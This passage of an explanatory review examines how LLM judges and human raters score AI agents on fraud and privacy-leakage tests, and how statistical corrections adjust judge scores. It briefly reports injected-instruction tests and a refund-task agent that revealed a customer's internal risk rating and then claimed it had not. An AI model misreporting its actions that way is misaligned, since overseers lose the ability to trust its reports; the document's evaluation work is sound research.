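| Language | Model C, fraud | Model C, leakage | Model D, fraud | Model D, leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 12% | 20% | 16% | 34% |
| French | 10% | 20% | 14% | 34% |
| Korean | 9% | 25% | 16% | 28% |
| Hindi | 27% | 25% | 44% | 52% |
| Kiswahili | 30% | 45% | 38% | 45% |
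| Mandarin | 34% | 52% | 45% | 65% |

The judges disagreed with people more about leakage than about fraud in every case except Model C in Hindi. However, the appendices don't fully match the headline results. Model D's rates for Hindi and Mandarin are all above 41%, which the headline results give as its highest overall rate for any language. The Mandarin appendix attributes part of its gap to runs that people marked NA, so it may have counted runs that the official definition excludes.

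Many of these disagreements may not have been about leaks, because an agent also failed a harmless task if it refused to do it or could not get a tool to work. In Farsi, the judges and people disagreed most on harmless tasks, at 44% for Model C and 54% for Model D, compared with 23% and 18% for malicious requests.

Seah and colleagues conclude that the judges tended to be more lenient than people, but there were large exceptions. Both judges were stricter than people in Mandarin, and Model D was stricter on leakage in Farsi. Japan's appendix shows that whether a judge was stricter or more lenient could also depend on the type of task. When a malicious user made the request in English, one judge passed 66% of Model A's runs and people passed 49%. On English leakage tasks with an injected instruction, the same judge passed only 28% and people passed 84%, so a single correction for leniency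 would widen that gap.

### Were the people right?

The report on the exercise also concludes that "models as evaluators do not perform as well as human evaluators". The exercise can't show this, because it used the human labels as the standard of correctness. The Mandarin appendix says only that the human labels "are believed correct".

Suppose people mislabel a share $h$ of runs, a judge mislabels a share $j$, and their mistakes are independent. The expected discrepancy rate is

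$$d = h(1-j) + j(1-h)$$

A discrepancy rate of 20% could mean that the people are always right and the judge is wrong 20% of the time, or the reverse. It could also mean that each is wrong about 11% of the time, or more often if they share some mistakes.

The human labels appear to contain errors, or at least inconsistencies. Seah and colleagues acknowledge that annotators sometimes reached different verdicts on the same run, and that some used NA much more readily than others. Annotators also disagreed about norms, such as whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Model B passed 28% of the harmless English tasks according to Japan's appendix but 12% according to Australia's, although both appendices appear to describe the same 25 tasks. Three other countries checked Singapore's English labels, but the report doesn't include how often they agreed.

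Some of the judges' mistakes are clear without a human standard. The judges classed a request for an agent to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. One judge labelled a run an "outright refusal" after noting that the agent had begun a harmful task. Other disagreements were about policy. When an agent started on a malicious request but paused to ask a question, people failed it for partial compliance, while some judges passed it because the harm never happened.

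The institutes may well be right that people did better than the judges, especially in languages the judges handled badly. An independent panel would need to label a random sample of the runs to measure the difference. The institutes kept the judges' verdicts off the main annotation sheet to reduce their influence on annotators, but annotators could still consult them.

### A follow-up with narrower questions

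Singapore and South Korea published a follow-up in June 2026 that tested only for leakage, without attackers. Baek and colleagues designed 12 office and customer service tasks, including the one with the two partners. Each institute built its own test system and ran three agents ten times on every task, for 720 runs. No agent was both fully correct and fully safe throughout. In one task, an impatient customer pressed for a supplier's name and prices. In all of Singapore's runs of this task, two of the agents met every legitimate request but also leaked something.

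The researchers replaced the single pass or fail with 5 to 15 yes-or-no questions per task. The questions were specific, asking, for example, whether an email contained an API key (a password that one program uses to access another) rather than whether it contained "sensitive information". An LLM judge answered them from the full record of the run, including the text of every email sent. The full record matters because agents can misreport what they have done. In a refund task, an agent noted that it must not reveal the customer's internal risk rating, revealed it, and then reported that it had not.

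People then checked the judge's answers in a tenth of the runs:

| Questions checked | Singapore's runs | South Korea's runs |
|---|---|---|
| Was the task done correctly? | 214 of 216 agreed | 207 of 216 agreed |
| Was the information handled safely? | 191 of 192 agreed | 183 of 192 agreed |
| All questions | 99.3% | 95.6% |

These rates are much higher than in the joint exercise, but the two are not directly comparable. A run with ten questions can have one disagreement and still count as 90% agreement. People and the judge agreed on every question in 91.7% of the runs in Singapore's sample. Most questions also had the same answer. In South Korea's runs, the judge found that agents met about 87% of the safety criteria that applied, so a judge that always answered "safe" would have agreed with people most of the time. The paper doesn't report how many of the actual leaks the judge caught,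 or whether people gave their own answers before seeing the judge's.

The remaining disagreements were mostly about how to apply a question. In one task, an agent had to summarise a list of software issues without repeating the secrets in them. It read only the titles, so it never saw any secrets. The judge marked it as handling the information safely, while the human reviewer marked the question NA because the agent's handling of secrets was never tested. The NA label can affect the results considerably. In South Korea's runs of its own six tasks, 19% of the safety questions for one agent were NA, mostly because it failed before reaching the risky step. Counting those as safe would have raised the agent's safety score for failing at the tasks.

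### A judge that misses leaks

*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 125 invented workplace tasks, such as sending a colleague feedback on their code. In each task, the agent finds four pieces of information that it should pass on and four that it should not, such as a plan to delay the colleague's promotion. An LLM judge decides whether the agent's final message used each piece. The judge's main fault was missing leaks. Across nine models, agents leaked an average of about 14% of the sensitive items.

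Three office workers with privacy training checked the judge on a sample of 25 tasks. The judge matched their majority label on 88% of sensitive items. The paper reports 43 mismatches. In 38 of them, people marked the information as used by the agent and the judge did not. The 43 seem to combine the judge's disagreements with each of the three people, because the 25 tasks contain only 100 sensitive items and the judge disagreed with the majority label on 12 of them.

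If those 12 followed the same pattern, the judge missed about 11 leaks and raised one false alarm. Fu and colleagues call the missed cases a small number, but leaks were uncommon to begin with. If the judge flagged 14 of the 100 items, in line with the benchmark's average, about 13 would have been real leaks. It would then have caught 13 of 24 leaks, a sensitivity of roughly 54%. This estimate is rough because Fu and colleagues don't report how many leaks the sample contained. But even with 88% agreement, the judge could have missed nearly half of them, so Fu and colleagues are right to treat their leakage rates as minimums.

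### A judge that sees too many

The automated judge in *MEDPRIV-BENCH* (Guan, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) had the opposite fault. The researchers added invented sensitive facts, such as that a patient was living in a car, to published patient histories and asked medical questions that were easier to answer well with those facts. The judge, a small language model trained to detect whether an answer implied each added fact, took about a twentieth of a second per answer. For comparison, pairs drawn from three nursing research students labelled 350 answers from seven models.

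The judge's sensitivity averaged 90.7% across the models, which is described in the paper as exceptionally high. But it agreed with the students on only 74.7% of answers, because it flagged 63.7% of them and the students flagged 47.3%. These figures imply a specificity of only about 60%, meaning that the judge flagged about two in five of the answers the students considered acceptable. Its precision was about 67% on this test, where leaks were common. If only 5% of answers contained a leak, precision would fall to about 11%.

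The errors also varied between models, which makes the judge unreliable for ranking them:

| Model | Answers flagged by the judge | Answers flagged by the students | Judge's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 69% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 80% | 41% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54% | 39% | 91% |
| GPT-5-nano | 28% | 41% | 58% |

According to the judge, Qwen leaked nearly three times as often as GPT-5-nano, but the students found no difference. Guan and colleagues suggest that the judge did poorly on GPT-5-nano's answers because they were the longest, averaging 652 words, and the judge processes long answers in pieces. Length can't be the whole explanation, since Qwen's answers were the second longest and the judge missed none of its leaks.

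The judge and the students labelled only whether an answer revealed a fact, not whether the reader was entitled to know it, so neither was really applying contextual integrity. For example, a nurse planning a patient's discharge may need to know that the patient has no refrigerator for their medicine. The benchmark would count an answer revealing this as a leak, whoever received it.

### Listing the protected facts

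A rater checking for improper disclosures must decide whether a fact is sensitive, whether this recipient may have it, and whether the output reveals it. Raters can disagree on each of these. If the evaluation lists in advance which facts each recipient must not have, the rater only has to decide whether the output reveals one of them.

*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tests agents that work across a user's calendar, messages and other applications. Each of its 117 scenarios lists what the agent must share and what it must not. In one, a user asks the agent to send a colleague the office supplies list, but the same shopping list also includes personal items. A program searches the output for the forbidden items, and an LLM judge looks for paraphrases. The judge's finding counts only if the wording of the output supports it. Two people checked a tenth of the benchmark without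 seeing the scorer's labels and agreed closely with them (kappa = 0.89).

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach in AgentCIScope, which has 936 tasks. Each task has a written "contract" that lists the protected facts and the people who must not receive them. To report a leak, the LLM judge has to state what leaked, where it went and at which step, so a person can check the claim without rereading the whole run. The researchers report high human agreement with both the contracts and the judge.

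The table shows how closely people and automated judges agreed in the other five studies. Those studies used different models, raters and measures, so the table can't show that one judge is better than another.

| Study | What the judge decided | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Seah and colleagues | Did the whole run pass or fail? | 59–85% of runs |
| Guan and colleagues | Did the answer imply an added fact? | 75% of answers |
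| Fu and colleagues | Did the message use this item? | 88% of items |
| Baek and colleagues | Did this specific thing happen? | 96% and 99% of questions |
| Goel and Gurevych | Did the output contain a listed item? | Kappa of 0.89 |

A list helps less when its entries are vague. Fu and colleagues also gave their judge and raters a list, but each entry was a whole email or document. Pairs of raters agreed only 84% to 86% of the time on whether the agent had used an item, about as often as they agreed on whether sharing it was appropriate. If an item is a complaint about an employee's conduct and the agent writes that "some colleagues have concerns", people can reasonably disagree about whether the agent used the complaint. A card number or an item on a shopping list leaves less room for doubt.

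Lists also miss leaks that nobody thought to include. A judge that checks only for API keys will pass an email containing a password, and a human who checks only for API keys will agree with the judge. To find such leaks, someone has to read a sample of outputs without the list. This is probably the best use of human raters once a list exists.

The list of facts an agent should withhold can be wrong. In AgentCIScope, an LLM judged each fact while playing three characters with strict, moderate and relaxed attitudes to privacy. The researchers kept only facts that all three thought the agent should withhold, and also checked them against privacy laws. This removes contested facts, which makes agreement easier. It may also leave out norms that matter to real people but that the LLM missed when imitating them.

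### What ordinary people notice

People may miss a leak when they are thinking about something else. In *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (2024), Zhang and colleagues asked 300 survey participants to write replies for personal tasks, such as answering an email, and compare them with an AI agent's. Many preferred the agent's reply, or thought both were good, even when the agent's revealed more. These choices raised the rate of harmful disclosure from 15.7% with people's own replies to 55.0%.

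The experiment is good evidence against relying on users to catch leaks when they approve an agent's messages. It is weaker evidence about crowd raters, because choosing a reply is different from searching it for private information. Raters who are asked a specific question and given the recipient's name would probably do better. But raters who give only an overall quality score could easily reward the more revealing answer, much as the raters in Hosking and colleagues' study missed errors in confident answers.

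People also disagree about what is private. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?* (Meisenbacher et al., 2025) compared the views of 677 survey participants with those of 13 LLMs on texts from ten datasets. The participants generally agreed little with one another, but the LLMs could predict the overall human view quite accurately. An LLM may therefore be a reasonable substitute for a crowd's average judgement, but the average doesn't show who would object. The study also concerned how private a text is, which doesn't determine whether a particular recipient may see it.

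A company could get more from a crowd by asking it to help list which disclosures are acceptable than by asking it to label model outputs. Raters would see a fact, a recipient and a reason for sharing, and say whether the disclosure was acceptable. Whoever sets the company's policy would decide the cases where the vote was close. The benchmark by Fu and colleagues contains 1,000 such items, which people would need to label only once. Labelling nine models' outputs on those items would take 9,000 judgements, plus another 1,000 for each new model.

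## Correcting automated scores with human labels

The judge in *CI-Work* missed many leaks and the judge in *MEDPRIV-BENCH* flagged too many answers, so neither judge's flagged rate was the true leakage rate. If people label some of the outputs a judge has labelled (the calibration set), researchers can estimate how often the judge errs and adjust its flagged rate. The adjustment doesn't show which outputs the judge got wrong, so a company that needs to find each leak still has to look for them.

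### From the flagged rate to the failure rate

A judge's flags are a mixture of true failures and false alarms. If $\pi$ is the true failure rate and $Se$ and $Sp$ are the judge's sensitivity and specificity, the expected flagged rate is

$$f = Se\,\pi + (1-Sp)(1-\pi)$$

Subtracting $\pi$ from both sides gives the bias of the raw score:

$$f - \pi = (1-Sp)(1-\pi) - (1-Se)\,\pi$$

The first term is the share of outputs that are false alarms, and the second is the share that are missed failures. For a judge with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, the two cancel when 20% of outputs are failures. The judge's estimate of the failure rate is too high when the true rate is below 20% and too low when it is above.

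Solving the first equation for $\pi$ gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, worked out for medical screening:

$$\pi = \frac{f + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

If this judge flags 12% of 5,000 outputs, the corrected failure rate is $(0.12 + 0.95 - 1)/(0.80 + 0.95 - 1) = 0.07/0.75 \approx 9.3\%$. Of its 600 flags, about 373 are true failures and 227 are false alarms. It also misses about 93 failures.

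A simpler correction multiplies the flagged rate by the judge's precision. Here precision is 373/600, or 62%, which gives a failure rate of 7.5%. That removes the false alarms but ignores the 93 missed failures. *A Coin Flip for Safety* adjusted its attack success rates this way, so the adjusted rates leave out any successful attacks that the judge missed. Researchers also have to add the failures among the unflagged outputs. These are 93 of 4,400, or 2.1%, and $0.12 \times 62.2\% + 0.88 \times 2.1\%$ comes to 9.3% again. Estimating that 2.1% requires human labels for some of the unflagged outputs.

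The denominator of the Rogan-Gladen formula, $Se + Sp - 1$, is called Youden's $J$. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Dividing by a small $J$ magnifies every error in the numerator, and these errors are larger relative to the true rate when failures are rare. If only 1% of outputs were failures, the same judge would flag 5.75% of them. Researchers who estimated its specificity at 96% instead of 95% would then report a failure rate of 2.3%. At 94%, they would get an impossible −0.3%, which in practice they would round up to zero, and they might conclude that the system never fails.

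### Subtracting the judge's average error

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that makes no assumptions about how the automated labels go wrong. In the simplest version, people label a random sample of outputs, and researchers subtract the automated judge's average error on that sample from its raw score.

Suppose people label 200 more outputs from the same source as the 5,000 and find 21 failures. The judge flags 28 of these 200 outputs, correctly identifying 17 of the failures and wrongly flagging 11 other outputs. It flags seven more outputs than people do, which overestimates the failure rate by 3.5 percentage points, so the corrected rate is $12\% - 3.5\% = 8.5\%$.

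The human labels alone would have given 10.5%. The corrected figure is lower because the judge flagged 14% of the sample but only 12% of the larger set, which suggests that the sample happened to contain more failures than usual. Another way to write the same estimate makes this clear:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{human rate in sample} + \lambda\,(\text{judge's rate overall} - \text{judge's rate in sample})$$

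Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives $10.5\% + (12\% - 14\%) = 8.5\%$. But many of the judge's flags are false alarms, so a two-point difference in flags is weak evidence of a two-point difference in failures. A later version, PPI++, chooses the $\lambda$ that gives the most precise estimate. Here that $\lambda$ is about 0.56, which gives an estimate of 9.4%. If the judge is useless, $\lambda$ falls to about zero and the method returns the human rate.

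### What 200 labels buy

Any correction has a margin of error, because the judge's error rates are themselves estimates. If the judge labels $n$ outputs, and people separately label $m_1$ failures and $m_0$ acceptable outputs, the approximate variance of the Rogan-Gladen estimate is

$$\frac{\dfrac{f(1-f)}{n} + (1-\pi)^2\,\dfrac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0} + \pi^2\,\dfrac{Se(1-Se)}{m_1}}{(Se+Sp-1)^2}$$

For simple prediction-powered inference with $m$ randomly chosen human labels, it is

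$$\frac{f(1-f)}{n} + \frac{(1-\pi)(1-Sp) + \pi(1-Se) - (f-\pi)^2}{m}$$

The approximate 95% margin is 1.96 times the square root of the variance. The table shows the results of these formulas for the judge that flags 12% of 5,000 outputs, with 200 human labels in each case.

| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen, 100 failures and 100 acceptable outputs | ±5.4 points |
| Rogan-Gladen, random sample | ±4.6 points |
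| Human labels alone, random sample | ±4.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±3.6 points |
| PPI++ | ±3.0 points |

The Rogan-Gladen correction does worse here than ignoring the judge. Splitting the labels equally between failures and acceptable outputs is also inefficient, because most of the uncertainty comes from the judge's specificity. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng et al., 2026) recommends labelling a small pilot batch first and using the judge's errors on it to decide the split. In this example, that rule gives about 157 acceptable outputs and 43 failures, which narrows the margin only to 4.5 points.

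The equal split would also require far more than 200 labels. At a failure rate of 9.3%, people would have to label about 1,070 random outputs to find 100 failures, and those labels alone would give a margin of 1.7 points without using the judge. Taking the 100 failures from outputs the judge flagged would be quicker, but the judge's sensitivity would then appear to be 100%. Rogan-Gladen makes more sense for a company that already has labelled failures from earlier tests, if the judge's error rates on them still apply.

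Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that with large random samples Rogan-Gladen always gives wider confidence intervals than prediction-powered inference unless the judge is perfect. They also compared the methods on human votes between pairs of chatbot answers. Two LLM judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, labelled 414 to 494 votes for each pair of models, and the methods used a random tenth of the human votes for calibration. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 points with the simple version of prediction-powered inference, and 76 to 96 points with Rogan-Gladen, where the widest interval was almost uninformative.

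The judges were poor, with $J$ between 0.14 and 0.46. By the usual formula, the 41 to 49 human votes alone would have given intervals of about 23 to 26 points, so the judges' scores seem to have added nothing, even with the best correction. Using the raw scores would have been worse, because in several comparisons the uncorrected interval didn't contain the true rate in any of 1,000 random splits of the data.

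### When the judge is worth using

Lee and colleagues worked out when a judge with the Rogan-Gladen correction gives a narrower margin than the same number of human labels alone. They assume that the calibration set is a large random sample and that the judge can label an unlimited number of outputs. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85.4%, and the failure rate must not be too close to 0% or 100%:

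| Sensitivity and specificity | Failure rates at which the corrected judge wins |
|---|---|
| 85% | None |
| 90% | 17% to 83% |
| 95% | 6% to 94% |
| 99% | 1% to 99% |

For the judge in the example, with accuracies of 80% and 95% on the two kinds of output, the range is 12.5% to 67.5%. The example's failure rate of 9.3% falls outside this range, which is why human labels alone did better in the earlier table. Many safety failures are rarer still. At a failure rate of 1%, a judge would need to be right about 99% of the time on both kinds of output for this correction to be useful.

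None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on chatbot votes met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, another set of answer comparisons, GPT-4.1-mini met it. Whether a judge is good enough therefore depends on the task as well as the model.

PPI++ has no such threshold. With a large enough sample it is at least as precise as human labels alone, because it can reduce the weight on the judge to zero. But the gain may be very small, and Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that there is a ceiling on it. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the correct ones, no correction can make the human labels worth more than

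$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

times as many. The proof covers pass-or-fail labels, a random sample of correct labels, and methods that are unbiased and use nothing except the two sets of labels. In the running example $\rho^2$ is about 0.45, so the ceiling is 1.8. Even if the judge labelled a billion outputs, 200 human labels would do the work of at most about 360.

Their main result is that the ceiling is at most two, meaning the judge can save at most half of the human labels, if the judge is right at least half the time but errs at least as often as the tested model fails. The judge in the example doesn't meet the second condition, since it errs on 6.4% of outputs and the model fails on 9.3%, but its ceiling is still below two.

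Safe models easily meet the condition. At a failure rate of 1%, the same judge would misjudge about 5% of outputs, and the ceiling would fall to 1.1. The judge would save about a tenth of the labels, even though people would need to label 10,000 random outputs to find 100 failures. It could still be useful for finding individual failures to fix, but it would hardly help measure how common they are.

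In tests on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found ceilings above two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no helped somewhat, but the ceiling stayed below two when the tested model was stronger than the judge. The models were from 2024, but the theorem does not depend on a model's age. Savings can be bigger when judging is much easier than the task itself. For example, checking whether an agent emailed a planted password is far easier than making an agent that never does.

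The theorem also applies to crowds. Researchers could treat the crowd as the cheap labeller and use the same formulas to correct its score with a smaller number of expert labels. If the crowd's majority vote is wrong more often than the model fails, the crowd labels can reduce the number of expert labels needed by at most half.

### When the outputs change

A company may want to calibrate its judge once and reuse the correction on next month's outputs. Whether this works depends on what has changed since calibration. Lee and colleagues assume that the failure rate may change but that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Under this assumption, Rogan-Gladen remains correct because it uses only those two rates from the calibration set. Prediction-powered inference becomes incorrect if the failure rate changes, because it relies on the judge's average error, which depends on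 the mix of failures and acceptable outputs.

The table shows the estimate each method would give, on average, if researchers calibrated the judge on the original outputs and applied the correction to new ones. It does not account for sampling error.

| New outputs | Raw score | Score × old precision | Prediction-powered inference | PPI++ | Rogan-Gladen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% are failures | 6.5% | 4.0% | 3.8% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
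| 9.3% are failures (no change) | 12.0% | 7.5% | 9.3% | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| 30% are failures | 27.5% | 17.1% | 24.8% | 18.3% | 30.0% |
| 9.3% are failures, but specificity falls to 90% | 16.5% | 10.3% | 13.9% | 12.0% | 15.4% |

PPI++ had the narrowest margin in the earlier comparison, but it performs poorly when the failure rate changes, because it relies most on the old human labels.

In the last row the failure rate is the same as before, but the judge raises more false alarms, perhaps because the new outputs are longer. Every method now gives a wrong estimate, and Rogan-Gladen is further off than either version of prediction-powered inference. Multiplying by the old precision comes closest, but only because its two errors partly cancel. Researchers would see a flagged rate of 16.5% either if failures had risen to 15.4% and the judge had not changed, or if the judge had got worse and failures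 had not risen. No formula can distinguish these cases from the flags alone, so researchers need new human labels.

Researchers can improve the correction if they can measure how the labelled and unlabelled outputs differ. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the judge's error rates separately for short and long responses, correcting each group's score, and combining the results. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also offers a version of its correction for judges whose accuracy varies between groups of outputs. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) extends prediction-powered inference to cases where the labelled and unlabelled items differ in measured characteristics. All of these methods need labels from every relevant group, and none can correct for unrecorded characteristics.

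### Sharing one calibration set between models

Comparing two models tempts researchers to save money by labelling only one model's outputs and applying the resulting error rates to both. But judges' error rates often differ between models, as they did for the judge in *MEDPRIV-BENCH*. If researchers use error rates measured on model B to correct the score of model A, the bias in A's failure rate is

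$$\frac{\pi_A(Se_A - Se_B) - (1-\pi_A)(Sp_A - Sp_B)}{Se_B + Sp_B - 1}$$

The last row of the previous table is an example. Suppose both models fail on 9.3% of outputs, but the judge's specificity is 95% on B and 90% on A. The shared correction gives the correct 9.3% for B but 15.4% for A, so two equally safe models appear to be about six percentage points apart.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a much larger error in real data. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. LLM judges read each model's reasoning, with the final answer removed, and decided whether it led to the correct answer. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a specificity of 99% for Qwen but only 75% for Gemma. The table gives Gemma's failure rate minus Qwen's, calculated from Fiedler's accuracy figures.

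| Method | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | −4.8 points | |
| Raw judge scores | +12.7 points | 7.9 to 17.3 |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's labels used for both | +33.0 points | 19.4 to 49.3 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate labels | +0.2 points | −52.8 to 63.5 |
| PPI++, separate labels | −14.9 points | −23.7 to −5.9 |

Gemma was the more accurate model, but the shared correction made it look far worse, with more false confidence than the raw scores. Separate labels removed the false confidence, though with Rogan-Gladen the interval became too wide to be useful. PPI++ used the same total number of labels as the shared correction and was the only method to get the direction clearly right, but it exaggerated the gap, and its interval excluded the true value.

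Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's $J$ for each model, and the difference between the two, before trusting a shared correction. In biology the difference was clear, with $J$ at 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. On the mathematics questions the evidence of a difference was much weaker, since $J$ was 0.40 and 0.52 and the interval for the difference included zero. The two models were almost equally accurate on these questions, but the shared correction still made Gemma's failure rate 8.9 points higher, with an interval that excluded zero. A shared correction can therefore be unsafe even when this check finds no clear difference in $J$, because a small sample can easily miss a difference large enough to matter.

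Switching to PPI++ while still sharing the labels would not help. Fiedler shows that PPI++ would have to set $\lambda$ to $1/J$ to remain unbiased, which turns it into Rogan-Gladen.

Leaving the scores uncorrected is risky too. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge can rank several models in exactly the reverse order, even though all of them are better than it is. If the judge marks yes-or-no answers by comparing them with its own, and every model answers correctly whenever the judge does, then the models differ only on questions the judge gets wrong. The judge marks correct answers to those questions as wrong, so better models get lower scores.

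Correcting automated scores with human labels also adds noise, which can make a correct ranking wrong. Lee and colleagues ranked six chatbots using GPT-4.1 as the judge. The raw scores gave exactly the right order in 86% of random splits of the data, but after correction with a tenth of the human labels, that fell to 46%. When two-fifths of the labels were used for calibration, the raw scores gave the right order in 61% of splits and the corrected scores in 75%. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the raw scores never gave the right order, but scores corrected with a tenth of the labels did so in 37% of splits.

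### A working procedure

Many companies split the labelling between an LLM judge and people, usually by sending people the cases where the judge is least certain. Slack, Wang and colleagues describe such a system at the labelling company Scale AI in *A Holistic Approach for Test and Evaluation of Large Language Models*. An LLM compared two answers several times, in both orders, and people took over when its verdicts varied too much. The system matched human preferences 86% of the time while automating up to about 20% of the work. Sending people only the uncertain cases can improve individual labels, but it can't measure the overall failure rate, because the judge's confident mistakes, such as passing well-written false citations, go uncounted.

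The following procedure uses people for both purposes:

1. Fix the judge's model, instructions and threshold, then have it label every output. Have a second automated judge, or a crowd if the budget allows, do the same.
2. Draw a random sample of outputs on which the two agree, including those that neither flagged.
3. Draw a larger share of the outputs on which they disagree. Select these at random too, and record the probability of selection for each group.
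4. Have an independent panel label both samples without seeing the earlier verdicts.
5. Weight each labelled output by one divided by its probability of selection, and use the weighted errors to correct the first judge's total.

Suppose the judge flags 600 of 5,000 outputs, as before, and a second judge disagrees with it on 400. The panel labels 300 outputs and records the first judge's mistakes.

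| | Outputs | Labelled | Outputs each label represents | False alarms found | Missed failures found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges agree | 4,600 | 200 | 23 | 3 | 2 |
| Judges disagree | 400 | 100 | 4 | 42 | 12 |

The first judge's estimated excess of flags is $23 \times (3-2) + 4 \times (42-12) = 143$. Subtracting this from its 600 flags leaves 457 failures, or 9.1% of outputs. Without the weights, the 300 labels would show an excess of 31 flags, or 10.3%, and the corrected failure rate would be a misleading 1.7%. Disagreements make up a third of the labels but only 8% of the outputs, so ignoring the weights exaggerates the judge's tendency to raise false alarms.

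The weighted estimate has a 95% margin of about 2.3 points, compared with 3.3 points for 300 random human labels and no judge. The 2.3-point margin is rough because it depends on only five mistakes among the outputs on which the judges agreed. Two of those five were failures that the first judge missed. Each represents 23 outputs, so finding one more or one fewer would move the estimate by almost half a point.

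Chen and colleagues give a more general form of this weighting, in which an output's probability of selection can depend on the judge's verdict and the output's features. Every output must have some chance of selection. Researchers can label every disagreement and give each a weight of one, but they can't treat cases they picked just because they noticed them as part of the random sample.

Raters in the DICES study needed two minutes per item. At that rate, 300 labels would take ten hours and all 5,000 would take 167 hours. The time saved is only worthwhile if the panel is accurate, because every correction in this section treats the human labels as the truth. If a crowd with a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 90%, like the one in the earlier worked example, replaced the panel, the corrected failure rate would settle at about 16% given enough labels. That is further from the true 9.3%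 than the judge's raw score of 12%. Ten hours of careful expert labelling would therefore be more useful here than a much larger number of crowd labels.

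## Sample sizes, error bars and reporting

A company that can pay for 1,000 human labels could collect one label on each of 1,000 outputs, or five labels on each of 200. If it only wants to know how often its system fails, labelling more outputs is nearly always better.

### Items against raters

Labels vary partly because some outputs are more likely than others to draw a flag, and partly because people who read the same output disagree. Call the first kind of variation the between-item variance, $\sigma_b^2$, and the second the within-item variance, $\sigma_w^2$. If $K$ people label each of $N$ outputs, the standard error of the flagged rate is

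$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{NK}}$$

The standard error is the typical distance between a study's estimate and the figure that unlimited outputs and labels would give.

With a between-item variance of 0.06 and a within-item variance of 0.12, one label on each of 1,000 outputs gives a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, while five labels on each of 200 outputs give 2.0 points. Both plans use 1,000 labels, so within-item variance contributes the same amount to the squared standard error, but the contribution from between-item variance is five times larger with 200 outputs.

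The gap narrows when raters disagree more. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) fitted a statistical model to the DICES chatbot safety labels. Their figures imply variances of about 0.02 and 0.19 for the "unsafe" label, so the two plans would have standard errors of 1.5 and 1.7 points.

The formula leaves out rater severity, the tendency of some people to flag more than others whatever they read. If severity has a variance of 0.01, a typical rater flags about ten percentage points more or less than average. With ten raters who share the work equally, severity alone gives a standard error of $\sqrt{0.01/10}$, or 3.2 percentage points, and labelling more outputs does not reduce it.

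| Outputs | Labels per output | Raters | Standard error without severity | With severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 1.3 points | 3.4 points |
| 200 | 5 | 10 | 2.0 points | 3.8 points |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10 | 0.4 points | 3.2 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 100 | 1.3 points | 1.7 points |

When ten people supply 1,000 labels, collecting ten times as many labels from them barely reduces the error, while spreading the 1,000 labels over 100 people halves it. How strict raters are matters less when researchers compare two models, provided that every rater labels equal numbers of outputs from each, because a strict rater then raises both failure rates by a similar amount.

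Researchers can estimate these variances from a pilot in which several people label the same outputs. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* covers a two-step method from educational testing. Researchers first measure each source of variation in a "G-study", then use the results in a "D-study" to choose the numbers of items and raters.

Adding raters from one pool doesn't show how a different pool would judge the same answers. *Whose Gold?* (2026) used 10,461 comparisons of six models' answers that both crowd workers and screened experts had labelled. The two groups disagreed on many comparisons but ranked the models identically, so publishing only the ranking would have hidden the disagreement.

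### When several raters are worth paying for

Researchers need several labels per output when they care about individual outputs. To measure a judge's sensitivity, for example, they need to know which outputs are failures. If the reference comes from single raters who are each wrong 10% of the time, a perfect judge will appear to be wrong 10% of the time. Measuring agreement between raters also takes at least two labels per output, though a random subset is enough. For a question about norms, such as whether a disclosure is acceptable, the split of opinion on each case may be the main result.

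Several labels also make sense when outputs are expensive to produce, as long agent runs can be. If each output costs $c_o$ and each label costs $c_l$, the number of labels per output that gives the smallest standard error for a fixed budget is

$$K = \sqrt{\frac{c_o}{c_l}\times\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}}$$

With the original variances, if an output costs \$4 and a label costs \$0.50, the best number of labels per output is four. A budget of \$1,800 would pay for 400 outputs with one label each, giving a standard error of 2.1 points, or 300 outputs with four labels each, giving 1.7 points.

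Research by Pandita and colleagues, from Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology, seems to point the other way on this trade-off. They built a simulator that generates human labels and the responses of two models. Model A responds exactly as the human population would, while some of model B's responses are noise. The researchers varied the budget from 100 to 50,000 labels and the number of raters per item from 1 to 500, and checked when a statistical test could tell the models apart. For each of five datasets, 1,000 labels or fewer were enough on at least one of four measures. At the smallest sufficient budget, there were almost always more than ten raters per item.

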